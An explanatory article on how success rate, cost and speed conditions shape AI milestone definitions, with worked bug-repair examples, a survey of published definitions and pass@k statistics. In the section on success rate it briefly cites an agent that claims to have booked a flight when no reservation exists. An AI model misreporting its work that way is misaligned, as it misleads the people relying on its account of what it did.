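# Reliability, cost and speed conditions in AI milestone definitions

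## Reliability, cost and speed as parts of a milestone definition

In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), a milestone is a level of AI ability whose arrival date people try to predict. The best-known milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a hypothetical AI that does at least as well as people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Other milestones are narrower, such as an AI that can take over the work of software engineers. Such definitions often don't specify how reliably the AI must do the work, how much it may cost or how quickly it must finish. Any of these conditions can determine whether a given AI has reached the milestone.

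Suppose a skilled software engineer needs four hours to find and fix a bug, and an AI fixes it in 6 of 10 attempts. Each attempt costs $10 and takes 20 minutes.

An AI that does this kind of work is an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, performs tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. Here the agent receives a description of the bug and, without human direction, reads the code, changes it, runs the program to see whether the fault is still there, and returns a new version.

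The agent's success rate is the share of its attempts that end in an acceptable result, in this case 60%. "Acceptable" also has to be defined. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. For the bug, an acceptable result could mean that the program passes its automatic tests or, more strictly, that the engineer in charge would accept the change. The same ten attempts could include six successes by the tests and four by the engineer's judgement.

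Even with the figure fixed at 60%, the milestone "AI can repair this bug" has several readings.

| Reading of the milestone | Success rate it requires | The imaginary AI, at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| An AI has repaired the bug | One success, in any number of attempts | Reached |
| An AI usually repairs the bug | More than 50% | Reached |
| An AI repairs the bug as often as skilled engineers do | 90%, if nine in ten engineers succeed | Not reached |
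| An AI repairs the bug practically every time | 99% or more | Not reached |

The loosest reading suits work where a single success has lasting value, such as a mathematical proof, which is still a proof if an AI finds it only once in a thousand attempts. It suits customer service badly, because each failed attempt affects a customer. Developers encounter the same difference when they test their own products. According to Anthropic, tests that start out measuring whether an agent can do something at all often become, once the agent is good at it, checks on whether it still does it reliably.

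How reliable a system must be depends largely on what happens after a failure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish tools whose output a person reviews before it takes effect from systems that act without review. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Similarly, a 60% success rate on software repairs may be plenty if an engineer reads every repair before release, but would be a disaster if the repairs went straight into a bank's payment software. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, puts the requirement at 98% or more for tasks where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to detect. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, gives self-driving cars as the classic case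 for a very high threshold, but adds that the right figure is unclear in general.

A success rate also treats all failures alike, so an attempt that leaves a bug unfixed counts the same as one that deletes customer records. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues treat the severity of failures separately from their frequency. Reliability is therefore a broader term than success rate. Bengio and colleagues define it as consistently performing an intended function under the conditions for which the system was designed. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, defines reliability as consistent performance over time and across repetitions, and uses "robustness" for success under disturbances.

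### Success on one task and the share of tasks solved

Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are standardised tests on fixed sets of tasks. An AI that scores 60% on a benchmark can be very different from the AI in the 60% example.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that average accuracy cannot separate an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. On a hypothetical benchmark of ten bugs, an agent that repairs the same six on every attempt and never repairs the other four would average 60%, as would an agent with a 60% chance of repairing each bug. Once a software team knew which six bugs the first agent could repair, it could assign them to that agent and stop checking the results, but further attempts at the other four would waste money. With the second agent, retrying a failed repair would be worthwhile, but the team would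 have to supervise its work on every bug.

They also propose a measure of this difference, called outcome consistency, which requires running every task several times. For each task they take the success rate *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. The steady agent has *p* = 1 on six bugs and *p* = 0 on four, so every term is 1 and its consistency is 1. The erratic agent has *p* = 0.6 on every bug, so its consistency is 0.2², or 0.04. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate.

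Real agents tend to fall between these extremes, with perhaps a 90% success rate on one task and 50% on another. A third agent might repair five of the bugs 90% of the time and the other five 30% of the time, which again averages 60%. If "can repair" means a success rate of at least 25%, this agent can repair all ten bugs. With a threshold of 50% it can repair five, and with a threshold of 95% it can repair none.

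A milestone that covers many tasks therefore needs two thresholds, one for the share of tasks and one for the success rate on each. "Almost all cognitive tasks" sets only the first, so two readers can assume very different success rates without noticing. A benchmark score from a single run of each task does not establish the success rate on each task either, because all three imaginary agents could produce the same score.

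Finally, faulty tests cause some failures. Anthropic describes a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same pass/fail verdict, and says that when a capable model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is most often broken. Broken tasks matter little when a milestone requires a 50% success rate, but if 2% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, no AI can reach a milestone that requires 99%.

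### The human baseline

The third reading in the table depends on how often people succeed. A human baseline is people's measured performance on the same tasks as the AI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, proposes testing a large sample of people with the same instructions, response format and access to tools as the AI. The sample would ideally be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

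For general cognitive tests that is a reasonable choice. For the bug it would set the bar close to zero, since most adults cannot program, and the imaginary AI would be far above "human level". Professional engineers who have never seen the program might succeed 90% of the time, as in the table, while the people who wrote it might always succeed, and in one hour instead of four. Engineers who must stop after two hours will also succeed less often than engineers who may take all day. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, developers who publish a human baseline state the number of participants, their expertise if they count as experts, the time they had, and any important differences between their test and the AI's.

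A human baseline matters because people fail too. Ho argues that high success thresholds sharply reduce what AI can do, but concedes that a fair reading has to compare the AI's success rate with the human one. A definition that requires 99% success on a task where experts achieve 70% describes performance well beyond human level, whatever the milestone is called.

### Cost, speed and checking

Cost parity is the point at which an AI does a task for no more than a human worker would cost. If an engineer costs an employer $100 an hour and takes four hours to fix a bug, the fix costs $400, so an AI that costs $10 an attempt seems to be well past cost parity.

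Four attempts in ten fail, however. If each attempt is independent of the others, the agent needs on average about 1.7 attempts for one good repair, which raises the price to about $17. Someone also has to find out which attempts were good. Verification means checking whether a piece of work is correct, and either a person or a program can do it. If the software comes with automatic tests that catch every bad repair, verification costs almost nothing. If an engineer must study each repair for an hour, an attempt costs $110 and a good repair about $183. At three hours of study per attempt, the price of a good repair is about $517, more than the engineer would have cost alone. The break-even point lies at 2.3 hours of checking per attempt. (These sums leave out the engineer's own failures, and the checking that human work needs.)

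Working speed is the time from receiving a task to delivering the result. Burnell and colleagues point out that a correct response is often useless if it comes late, as when a self-driving car identifies a hazard too slowly, and that a system that fixes a coding bug in one minute will probably be far more useful than one that takes six hours. The imaginary agent takes 20 minutes where the engineer takes four hours, so it works twelve times as fast. Counting an hour of checking per attempt and the repeated attempts, a good repair takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes, which is less than twice as fast as the engineer. With three hours of checking per attempt, the agent is slower than the engineer. According to METR, a person working with an AI also spends time writing the instructions, waiting for the output, checking it, and writing some of the code by hand.

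A developer can trade these conditions against one another. If three copies of the agent work on the bug at the same time, they still finish in 20 minutes, but the bill rises to $30 and the chance that at least one copy succeeds rises to about 94%. With good automatic tests to pick out a successful copy, the developer gets a higher success rate for more money. A definition that sets a success rate but no cost limit lets a developer spend any amount to reach it. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* raises this issue with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that solved visual puzzles but used so much computing that the price made routine use on similar problems impractical.

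Making several attempts and keeping the best one improves reliability only where the results are easy to check, and that varies by field. Software is comparatively easy to check because a program can be run and tested. For a research report, as Anthropic notes, experts may disagree about whether the work is comprehensive, and no test could identify the best of three drafts.

### Why forecasters care

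Suppose two forecasters both expect the agent's success rate on bugs of this kind to be 60% this year, 80% next year, 90% the year after, and 99% in six years. Asked when AI will be able to do such work, one takes this to mean "usually" and answers that it already can. The other takes it to mean "practically every time" and answers that it will take six years. They agree about the pace of progress, but their answers differ because they require different success rates.

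Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence and forecasts AI progress, writes that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change in the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. For example, if the strict version of a milestone arrives four years after the loose one, someone who expects the loose version in two years would expect the strict version in six, which is three times as long. The same gap would lengthen a forty-year forecast by only 10%.

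Cotra's own example is the automation of AI research. She once defined it as the point at which the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%, a figure she calls pretty arbitrary. She has since described three milestones in this automation. At "adequacy", AI systems can make some progress with no humans at all, however slowly and wastefully. At "parity", a company would lose more by giving up its AIs than by giving up its people. At "supremacy", research would go faster without the people, who are no longer worth the cost of their food or the overhead of dealing with them. Adequacy sets almost no requirements for cost or speed, which account for most of the difference between it and supremacy. Her guessed dates for adequacy and parity are a couple of years apart.

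Some forecasters include these conditions in their forecasts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) limits its prediction to a 50% success rate and to tasks that are easy and cheap to verify. Without those two qualifiers, the claim would be much bolder.

Other parts of a milestone definition besides reliability, cost and speed also affect its forecast date. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, criticises a widely quoted AGI question on the forecasting site Metaculus as too strict because it includes general robotic abilities, which lag behind other abilities. In another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra observes that people interpret phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" very differently.

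Her solution is to start with the purpose of the forecast, since different purposes call for different milestones. An employer deciding whether to hire engineers next year wants to know whether AI can do the work for the same cost, including the cost of checking it. A hospital that plans to let software set drug doses needs a success rate near 100%, and would accept higher costs and longer waits to get it. An official worried about an AI-assisted attack on the power grid has to count a single success, even after a thousand failures.

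## What published milestone definitions require

Most forecast milestones have a published definition, but few definitions cover reliability, cost and speed together. The oldest comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 forecast that computers would pass for human in a short typed conversation. OpenAI defined AGI in its 2018 charter. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first report on the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, introduced high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and a companion milestone, full automation of labor. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on "weakly general" AI and a stricter one on the first general AI system. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts for another definition of AGI.

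The remaining milestones are stages in the automation of AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defined the superhuman coder for the scenario *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced this headline milestone with the Automated Coder, followed by the Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern".

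| Milestone | Core of the definition | Success rate | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast | A computer passes for human in conversation | Judges identify it at most 70% of the time after five minutes | None | Fast enough to converse |
| AGI, OpenAI Charter | Highly autonomous systems outperform people at most economically valuable work | None | None | None |
| HLMI | Unaided machines do every task better than human workers | None | Lower than human workers' | None |
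| Full automation of labor | For any occupation, machines could do the work better than people | None | Lower than human workers' | None |
| "Weakly general" AI, Metaculus | One system passes a Turing test, a language test and a school maths exam, and learns an Atari game | 90% on the language test, 75th percentile on the exam | None | Under 100 hours of play to learn the game |
| First general AI, Metaculus | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car, and answers exam and programming questions | One demonstration for the Turing test and the car; 75% in every exam subject and 90% on average; 90% on programming | None | None |
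| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | None | At most five times human labor | None |
| Superhuman coder | AI does any coding task that the company's best engineer does | None | 30 agents per human engineer, on 5% of the company's computing power | 30 times the best engineer's |
| Automated Coder, 2025 wording | AIs alone are as productive as human coders alone | None | 5% of the company's computing power | Project moves as fast as with human coders alone |
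| Automated Coder, 2026 wording | Company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AIs | Part of the choice | Part of the choice | Part of the choice |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, 2025 wording | AI does all AI research, with the judgement of the top researcher | None | 1% of computing power, plus 5% for coding | As for the Automated Coder |
| TED-AI | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | None | Half of US AI computing power for any 10% of remote jobs | Three months to prepare |
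| Automated research intern, OpenAI | AI does well-defined research tasks under human direction | None | None | None |

### Pass marks and missing success rates

Turing expected that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a machine from a person after five minutes of questioning, so a machine that deceives three judges in ten would meet his standard. Later writers often set a higher bar. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, in a passage quoted in *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure* (2022), describes the test as whether a machine's answers are "indistinguishable from those of a human". Judges who cannot distinguish the two would guess right half the time. A machine that judges identify in 65% of conversations would therefore meet Turing's standard but not Brynjolfsson's.

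Metaculus's stricter question requires a system that can "reliably pass" a two-hour Turing test in which judges are instructed to ask difficult questions. However, under the full criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces for a prediction market, a single demonstration is enough. A system that passes one such test in ten would therefore meet this requirement once it had taken enough tests. The same rule applies to the robot task, assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, so a system could fail nine times and still meet the requirement by succeeding on the tenth.

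The question's exam marks are shares of questions answered correctly, so, like benchmark scores, they don't show how reliably the system answers any one question. For the programming problems, the criteria count "top-1" accuracy, meaning the system gets one answer per problem. Under top-*k* accuracy, it would produce *k* answers and the best would count. The top-1 rule stops a developer from raising the score by submitting more answers. This rule is the closest either Metaculus question comes to limiting cost, although it doesn't limit how long the system may compute before answering.

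The AI Impacts surveys also contain narrower milestones, 32 of them in the first survey, and some have conditions that HLMI lacks. For laundry, the AI has to fold clothes as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee. For the computer game StarCraft II, it has to beat the best human players at least half the time. A robot that folds a shirt perfectly in ten minutes fails the laundry milestone. It may well be cheaper than the employee, but whether it meets the HLMI standard for the same task depends on the respondent, because the definition doesn't specify whether slow work can count as "better".

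Few of the broad definitions include a success rate, and the sources don't directly explain why. Judging by their wording, the reason may be that most definitions compare AI with people, and "better than human workers" seems to cover reliability already, since a worker who fails more often is normally a worse worker. The comparison is enough when one side is better in every respect. It is not enough for an AI that does nine jobs very well and ruins the tenth, because the reader has to decide how much the ruined job counts against the other nine.

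Choosing a suitable success rate is also hard. Lifland and Jurkovic needed one to forecast the superhuman coder milestone, whose definition doesn't specify one. They reasoned that a rate somewhat below 50% would be enough if the AI's skills were as evenly spread as those of the human staff, but current AIs are more uneven. They guessed that an AI that succeeds on 40% of tasks within human cost and time would reach only 45–50% if it could take ten times as long, which suggests that extra time doesn't fix most of its failures. They therefore considered a threshold of 90% or more, but settled on 80% because they expected a superhuman coder to have more even skills than current AIs and because METR publishes data at that level. They called the figure "highly uncertain".

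A definition can require human-level reliability without giving a number. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company staff and others about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They told respondents to count a capability as achieved only if an AI could do it "as inexpensively and as reliably as humans today". This covers both reliability and cost, which is rare. Speed appears only in some of the examples, such as the moderate scenario's robots that do the dishes as quickly as people. The drawback is that respondents have to know or guess how often people fail at each task.

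OpenAI's charter and its research intern milestone set no conditions for reliability, cost or speed. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition METR quotes in an overview of AGI definitions. "Outperform" could mean better, faster, cheaper or some mixture. The same overview includes a 1997 definition that requires AI to rival the human brain in "complexity and speed", so speed conditions date back to at least 1997.

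By "research intern", OpenAI means a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. On the loosest reading, a few successes on such tasks would suffice. The definition also allows a great deal of human help. In OpenAI's own data, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* notes that chief executive Sam Altman originally spoke of "an intern-level AI research assistant". That phrase at least suggests a comparison with human interns, who also fail and need help. The final wording mentions only how long the tasks would take a skilled researcher, so outsiders have no pass mark for checking OpenAI's announcement.

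### What "feasible" does to a cost condition

Cost conditions are more common than success rates, but several apply to machines that need not have been built. The AI Impacts surveys define full automation of labor as the point when, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) records, the surveys told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore advantages that come from simply being human, such as acceptance as a jury member.

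These instructions keep the definition focused on what machines can do, even if a country bans robot surgeons or hospitals take twenty years to buy them. But they also make the cost condition vague, because a machine that nobody has built has no price. Suppose 2,000 people work in some occupation and together cost their employers $100 million a year. A machine could do all their work for $20 million a year in running costs, after $2 billion of development. On running costs alone, it is far cheaper than the workers. With development spread over ten years, it costs $220 million a year, more than twice as much as they do, and no company would build it for this occupation alone. Either calculation is consistent with the words "more cheaply".

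A milestone of this kind can also be reached without anyone noticing, since no product has to appear on the market. Readers easily mistake feasibility for adoption. In the largest of the surveys, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* attributes the gap to a lag between technical feasibility and the transformation of society. The definitions do not support this, because full automation also concerns what machines could do. The cost condition cannot explain the gap either, since it is the same in both definitions.

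The Forecasting Research Institute requires a commercially available system rather than a hypothetical one. The system's inference cost, meaning the cost of running the finished model, may be at most five times the cost of equivalent human labor. In the software bug example, the engineer's repair costs $400, so the AI may use up to $2,000 of computing, and the imaginary agent needs about $17. With three hours of checking per attempt, the agent costs the employer more than the engineer alone would, but it still meets the institute's cost condition because checking is not an inference cost.

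People also drop conditions when they summarise a definition. A footnote to the institute's own article describes the AGI question as the first year in which a commercial AI system outperforms "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This wording replaces the 90th-percentile professional with the top performer and omits the cost limit.

Definitions for AI research usually measure cost as a share of a company's computing power. The superhuman coder definition requires that a company can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent working 30 times as fast as the best engineer. If the company has 200 research engineers, it needs 6,000 agents, and a bug that takes its best engineer four hours must take an agent eight minutes. Together, the agents could do as much work as 900 copies of the engineering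 team in which everyone was as fast as the best engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic specify that the factor of 30 refers to the time a task takes, however fast the AI writes or "thinks". An agent that needs several attempts could therefore still qualify if its average time per finished task were short enough, so the speed condition partly makes up for the lack of a required success rate.

The Automated Coder also has 5% of the computing budget, but in the 2025 wording it only has to match the company's human coders. AI Futures Project acknowledges that this is a much weaker efficiency requirement. If a company doubles its computing power, the 5% doubles too, so an AI that previously needed too much computing power to qualify may now qualify without having improved. The definition limits this effect by specifying that the AI is "dropped into present day", but whether it qualifies would still depend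 on the size of the company.

The cost limit for TED-AI is looser still. With the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, the AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, but it need only be able to do any 10% of them at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. At that rate, doing all 95% together would take almost five times the computing power that the country has. An AI could therefore meet the limit long before there was enough computing power to replace most remote workers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a later post from the same group, describes TED-AI as AIs that "can automate all white-collar work". Readers who see only that phrase may expect something much closer to mass replacement.

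### Exchange tests

The definitions above all set explicit conditions, such as a pass mark, a price limit or a speed. A milestone can also be defined by an exchange test, which is based on which of two things someone would rather give up. The Automated Coder has been defined this way since *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) described it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Cotra's "parity" milestone for AI research is also defined by an exchange test.

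This one choice reflects reliability, cost and speed. If the AIs make many mistakes, the company has to spend time finding and fixing them or suffer the consequences. If the AIs are slow, its next model comes later, and if they use a lot of computing power, less remains for experiments. The company weighs all this against what its engineers achieve and what they cost. Nobody has to choose a success rate in advance, and a disastrous failure counts for more than a trivial one, whereas a plain success rate counts them equally.

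But the result depends on more than the AI. Let *V*(AI) be the value of a year's progress with AIs and no engineers, *V*(people) the value with engineers and no AIs, and *C* the yearly cost of each. The company prefers to keep the AIs when

*V*(AI) − *C*(AI) > *V*(people) − *C*(people).

Suppose a year's progress is worth $8.5 billion with the AIs alone and $9 billion with the engineers alone. The AIs' computing power costs $0.5 billion and the engineers' salaries $0.8 billion. After these costs, the company is left with $8.0 billion from the AIs or $8.2 billion from the engineers, so it keeps the engineers and the milestone has not arrived. A change in prices can make the milestone arrive even if the AI stays the same. If competition for staff raises salaries to $1.2 billion, the engineers' value after costs falls to $7.8 billion and the company would rather keep the AIs. If salaries stay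 the same and the price of computing halves, the AIs' value after costs rises to $8.25 billion and the company would also rather keep the AIs.

The choice also differs between firms. A company that writes software for medical devices would put a higher price on each mistake than one that writes code for its own experiments, and might keep its engineers for years longer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) removes some of this variation by specifying the leading AI company. But the leading company can change, and so can its salaries and computing prices.

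A more serious problem is that nobody can observe the choice, because companies use engineers and AIs together and none has to give up all of one or the other. Managers can only give an opinion about two situations they have never experienced. The smaller decisions that companies do make are poor substitutes. The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* reports that Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told a reporter he would choose the company's model GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. This is a kind of exchange test, but it concerns one junior colleague and most tasks, and Brown works for the company that sells the model. Someone who would replace the next intern might still refuse to give up the whole engineering staff.

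The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* defines the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone as the point at which the company would rather rely solely on automated researchers than have a team of the best human researchers in the world without AIs. No company employs such a team, so the company's managers would have to estimate the performance of both the automated researchers and the human team.

Forecasters therefore have to translate an exchange test into something they can measure, which brings back the number that the test had avoided. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate how long a task an AI must be able to complete at an 80% success rate before it counts as an Automated Coder. The milestone's definition stayed the same, but early in 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of the required task length from three years of skilled human work to one year, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed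 him.

By August the group regarded this translation as a major weakness of its method. Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. They now prefer to use uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of the people who use it. Kokotajlo estimates that an Automated Coder corresponds to a coding uplift of 20, while the group's full model gives 32. His estimate is lower because the model does not account for companies using AIs even for coding tasks that the AIs do less efficiently than people.

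An exchange test comes closer to something observable when it applies to single tasks. According to a footnote in the *AI Futures Model*, the natural meaning of a time horizon of length *X* is that an employer is better off hiring a person for coding tasks that take people much longer than *X*, and better off using the AI for much shorter ones. Employers make this choice, and their records could show the task length at which they switch. That length would still change with salaries and computing prices, and it may not be the length at which the AI succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. For example, an AI that usually fails may still be worth trying first on a five-minute task that a program can check immediately.

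## Probability of success over repeated attempts

A success rate describes one attempt, but an AI can usually attempt the same task many times. How useful a 60% success rate is depends on how people use those attempts. A programmer with automatic tests can run an AI until one of its fixes passes, but every customer who asks an airline's AI agent to change a flight expects it to work the first time.

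Researchers measure the programmer's situation with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. They measure the airline's with pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. Suppose the AI succeeds at the task with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of another. Then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

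pass^k = *p*ᵏ

At *p* = 0.6, the probability that all eight attempts fail is 0.4⁸, or 0.07%, so pass@8, the probability of at least one success, is 99.9%. The probability that all eight succeed, pass^8, is 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote short computer programs. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to succeed consistently.

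Majority voting means running a task several times and keeping the most common answer. When all the answers come from one model, researchers often call it self-consistency. For a yes/no question and an odd number of votes *m*, the majority is right with probability

Σ (*m* choose *j*) · *p*ʲ · (1 − *p*)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* from (*m* + 1)/2 to *m*,

where "*m* choose *j*" is the number of ways to pick *j* votes out of *m*. With nine votes, at least five must be right, and at *p* = 0.6 this happens 73% of the time. It takes about 100 votes to reach 98%, because each vote is only a little better than a coin toss. Below 50%, voting makes things worse. At *p* = 0.4, a majority of nine is right only 27% of the time.

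### Estimates from a limited number of runs

Nobody knows *p* exactly. Testers run a task *n* times, count *c* successes, and estimate the two measures from those figures:

pass@k ≈ 1 − (*n* − *c* choose *k*) / (*n* choose *k*)

pass^k ≈ (*c* choose *k*) / (*n* choose *k*)

The formulas give the share of all possible groups of *k* runs, drawn from the *n*, that contain at least one success (pass@k) or only successes (pass^k). Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 runs and *k* is 3. There are 120 possible groups of three runs. Four contain only failures, so the estimate for pass@3 is 116/120, or 96.7%. Twenty contain only successes, so the estimate for pass^3 is 16.7%. One set of runs can provide estimates for several values of *k*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of 200 runs with 50 successes, which yields a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@10 of about 94%.

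These estimators are unbiased, which means they would be right on average if testers repeated the whole evaluation many times. A simpler method is to replace *p* with *c*/*n*, as *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), a blog post for developers, does for pass^k. But the result is too high on average, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. When *c*/*n* is raised to a power, a value above *p* raises the estimate more than a value equally far below *p* lowers it. For an agent with a true success rate of 60% and ten runs, the simple estimate of pass^3 averages 25.9%, while the true value is 21.6%.

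However, the unbiased estimator is always zero when *c* is smaller than *k*. An agent with six successes in ten runs gets an estimated pass^8 of zero, although a true success rate of 60% would give 1.7%. For this reason, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks with 20 runs each, reports the simple estimate despite its bias.

Milletarì and Kundu point out that a score of 0% or 100% over *n* runs doesn't prove that success is impossible or certain. An agent with a 95% success rate has a 36% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on a task, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure. A milestone that requires 99% on each of many tasks therefore takes many runs to confirm, even after an AI has reached it.

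### Why the average misleads

The formulas apply to one task at a time. One agent might succeed 60% of the time on every task, while another might always succeed on half of its tasks and 20% of the time on the other half. Both average 60%.

| | Even agent | Uneven agent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% | 60% |
| pass@8 | 99.9% | 91.6% |
| Majority of nine, yes/no tasks | 73% | 51% |
| pass^8 | 1.7% | 50.0% |
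| Eight different random tasks, all successful | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The uneven agent's pass^8 is 50% because it completes the easy half every time and almost never succeeds eight times in a row on the hard half. Its pass@8 is lower than the even agent's because all eight attempts at a hard task fail about 17% of the time. Putting only the 60% average into the formulas would give the even agent's results for both agents. Milletarì and Kundu therefore recommend computing each measure for each task and then averaging.

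The uneven agent is completely reliable on half of its tasks, though people would call both agents unreliable. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a pass^k far below pass@k suggests that success depends heavily on chance. The gap is 98 percentage points for the even agent and 42 for the uneven one. Real agents can be uneven too. One that Yao and colleagues tested averaged about 61% on retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%, compared with 2% for an agent with the same average that was equally likely to succeed on every task.

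Pass^k measures repeated success at the same task, so it leaves out how an agent does on a series of different tasks, which is what most workers face (see the last row of the table). *Pass@k vs Pass^k* gives the example of an airline agent that succeeds 70% of the time and calculates that it handles three requests in a row correctly 34.3% of the time. If the requests come from different customers with different problems, that figure holds whether the agent is equally reliable on every problem or better at some than others, but it is no longer pass^3. An agent can have a high pass^k and still rarely get through a varied day's work without a mistake, unless someone keeps the hard tasks away from it.

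### When majority voting helps

The case for majority voting rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right on a yes/no question, and their errors are independent, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right. *Minority Sentinel* (2026), a paper on overruling votes among AI agents, notes that this guarantee fails when errors are not independent.

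When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win a vote with less than 50%, as long as it gets more votes than any other answer. Suppose an AI solves a maths problem in 30% of runs. If its other runs are spread across dozens of different wrong numbers, a large enough vote will almost always pick the right one. If 40% of runs instead produce the same wrong number, a larger vote makes that number more likely to win.

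Runs of the same model can repeat a mistake more often when the model writes out its working before it answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two versions of the open model Qwen3 with this reasoning mode on and off, asking each question eight times. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question matched more often with reasoning on. On one set of maths problems, the rate rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. Voting was not clearly worse overall, however. The models were right more often with reasoning on, so there were 2.7 times fewer questions on which most runs were wrong and shared mistakes could decide the vote.

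With weaker models, voting over repeated answers can raise average accuracy while lowering the chance of a right answer on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, asked two small models 198 graduate-level science questions and sampled at least 64 answers per question. Voting over 64 answers raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, but lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% and 65.7% of questions, respectively. Average accuracy still rose because the vote gained a lot on a few questions and lost a little on many. The questions have four options, so the second model was barely better than a guess, and the result is little evidence about models that answer most such questions correctly.

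A strong model gains little from voting over repeated attempts, because most of its first answers are already correct. When a model solves 98% of a set of maths problems on the first try, *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) puts the useful number of attempts at effectively one for most of them.

Shared mistakes limit the accuracy of a majority vote, even when the workers' average accuracy looks good. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine AI workers who sometimes enter a "shared failure", in which all of them become more likely to err. An ambiguous instruction could cause this. Suppose it happens in a third of cases, and each worker is right 20% of the time in those cases and 80% of the time otherwise. Each worker is then right 60% of the time overall. A majority of the nine is right only 66% of the time, compared with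 73% for independent workers with the same average accuracy. Adding more workers cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 67%, whereas with independent workers it would approach 100%.

In the same example, pass@8 falls from 99.9% to 94.4% because the shared failures tend to affect all eight attempts. pass^8 rises from 1.7% to 11.2% because successes also tend to occur together. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) lists a common prompt template, stored data reused across runs, and task difficulty as conditions that repeated runs can share.

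Using different models instead of one might make the mistakes more varied. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports good results from this approach and considers the difference between the models' errors decisive. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied AI models that judge other models' work, found that errors were about as similar between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company.

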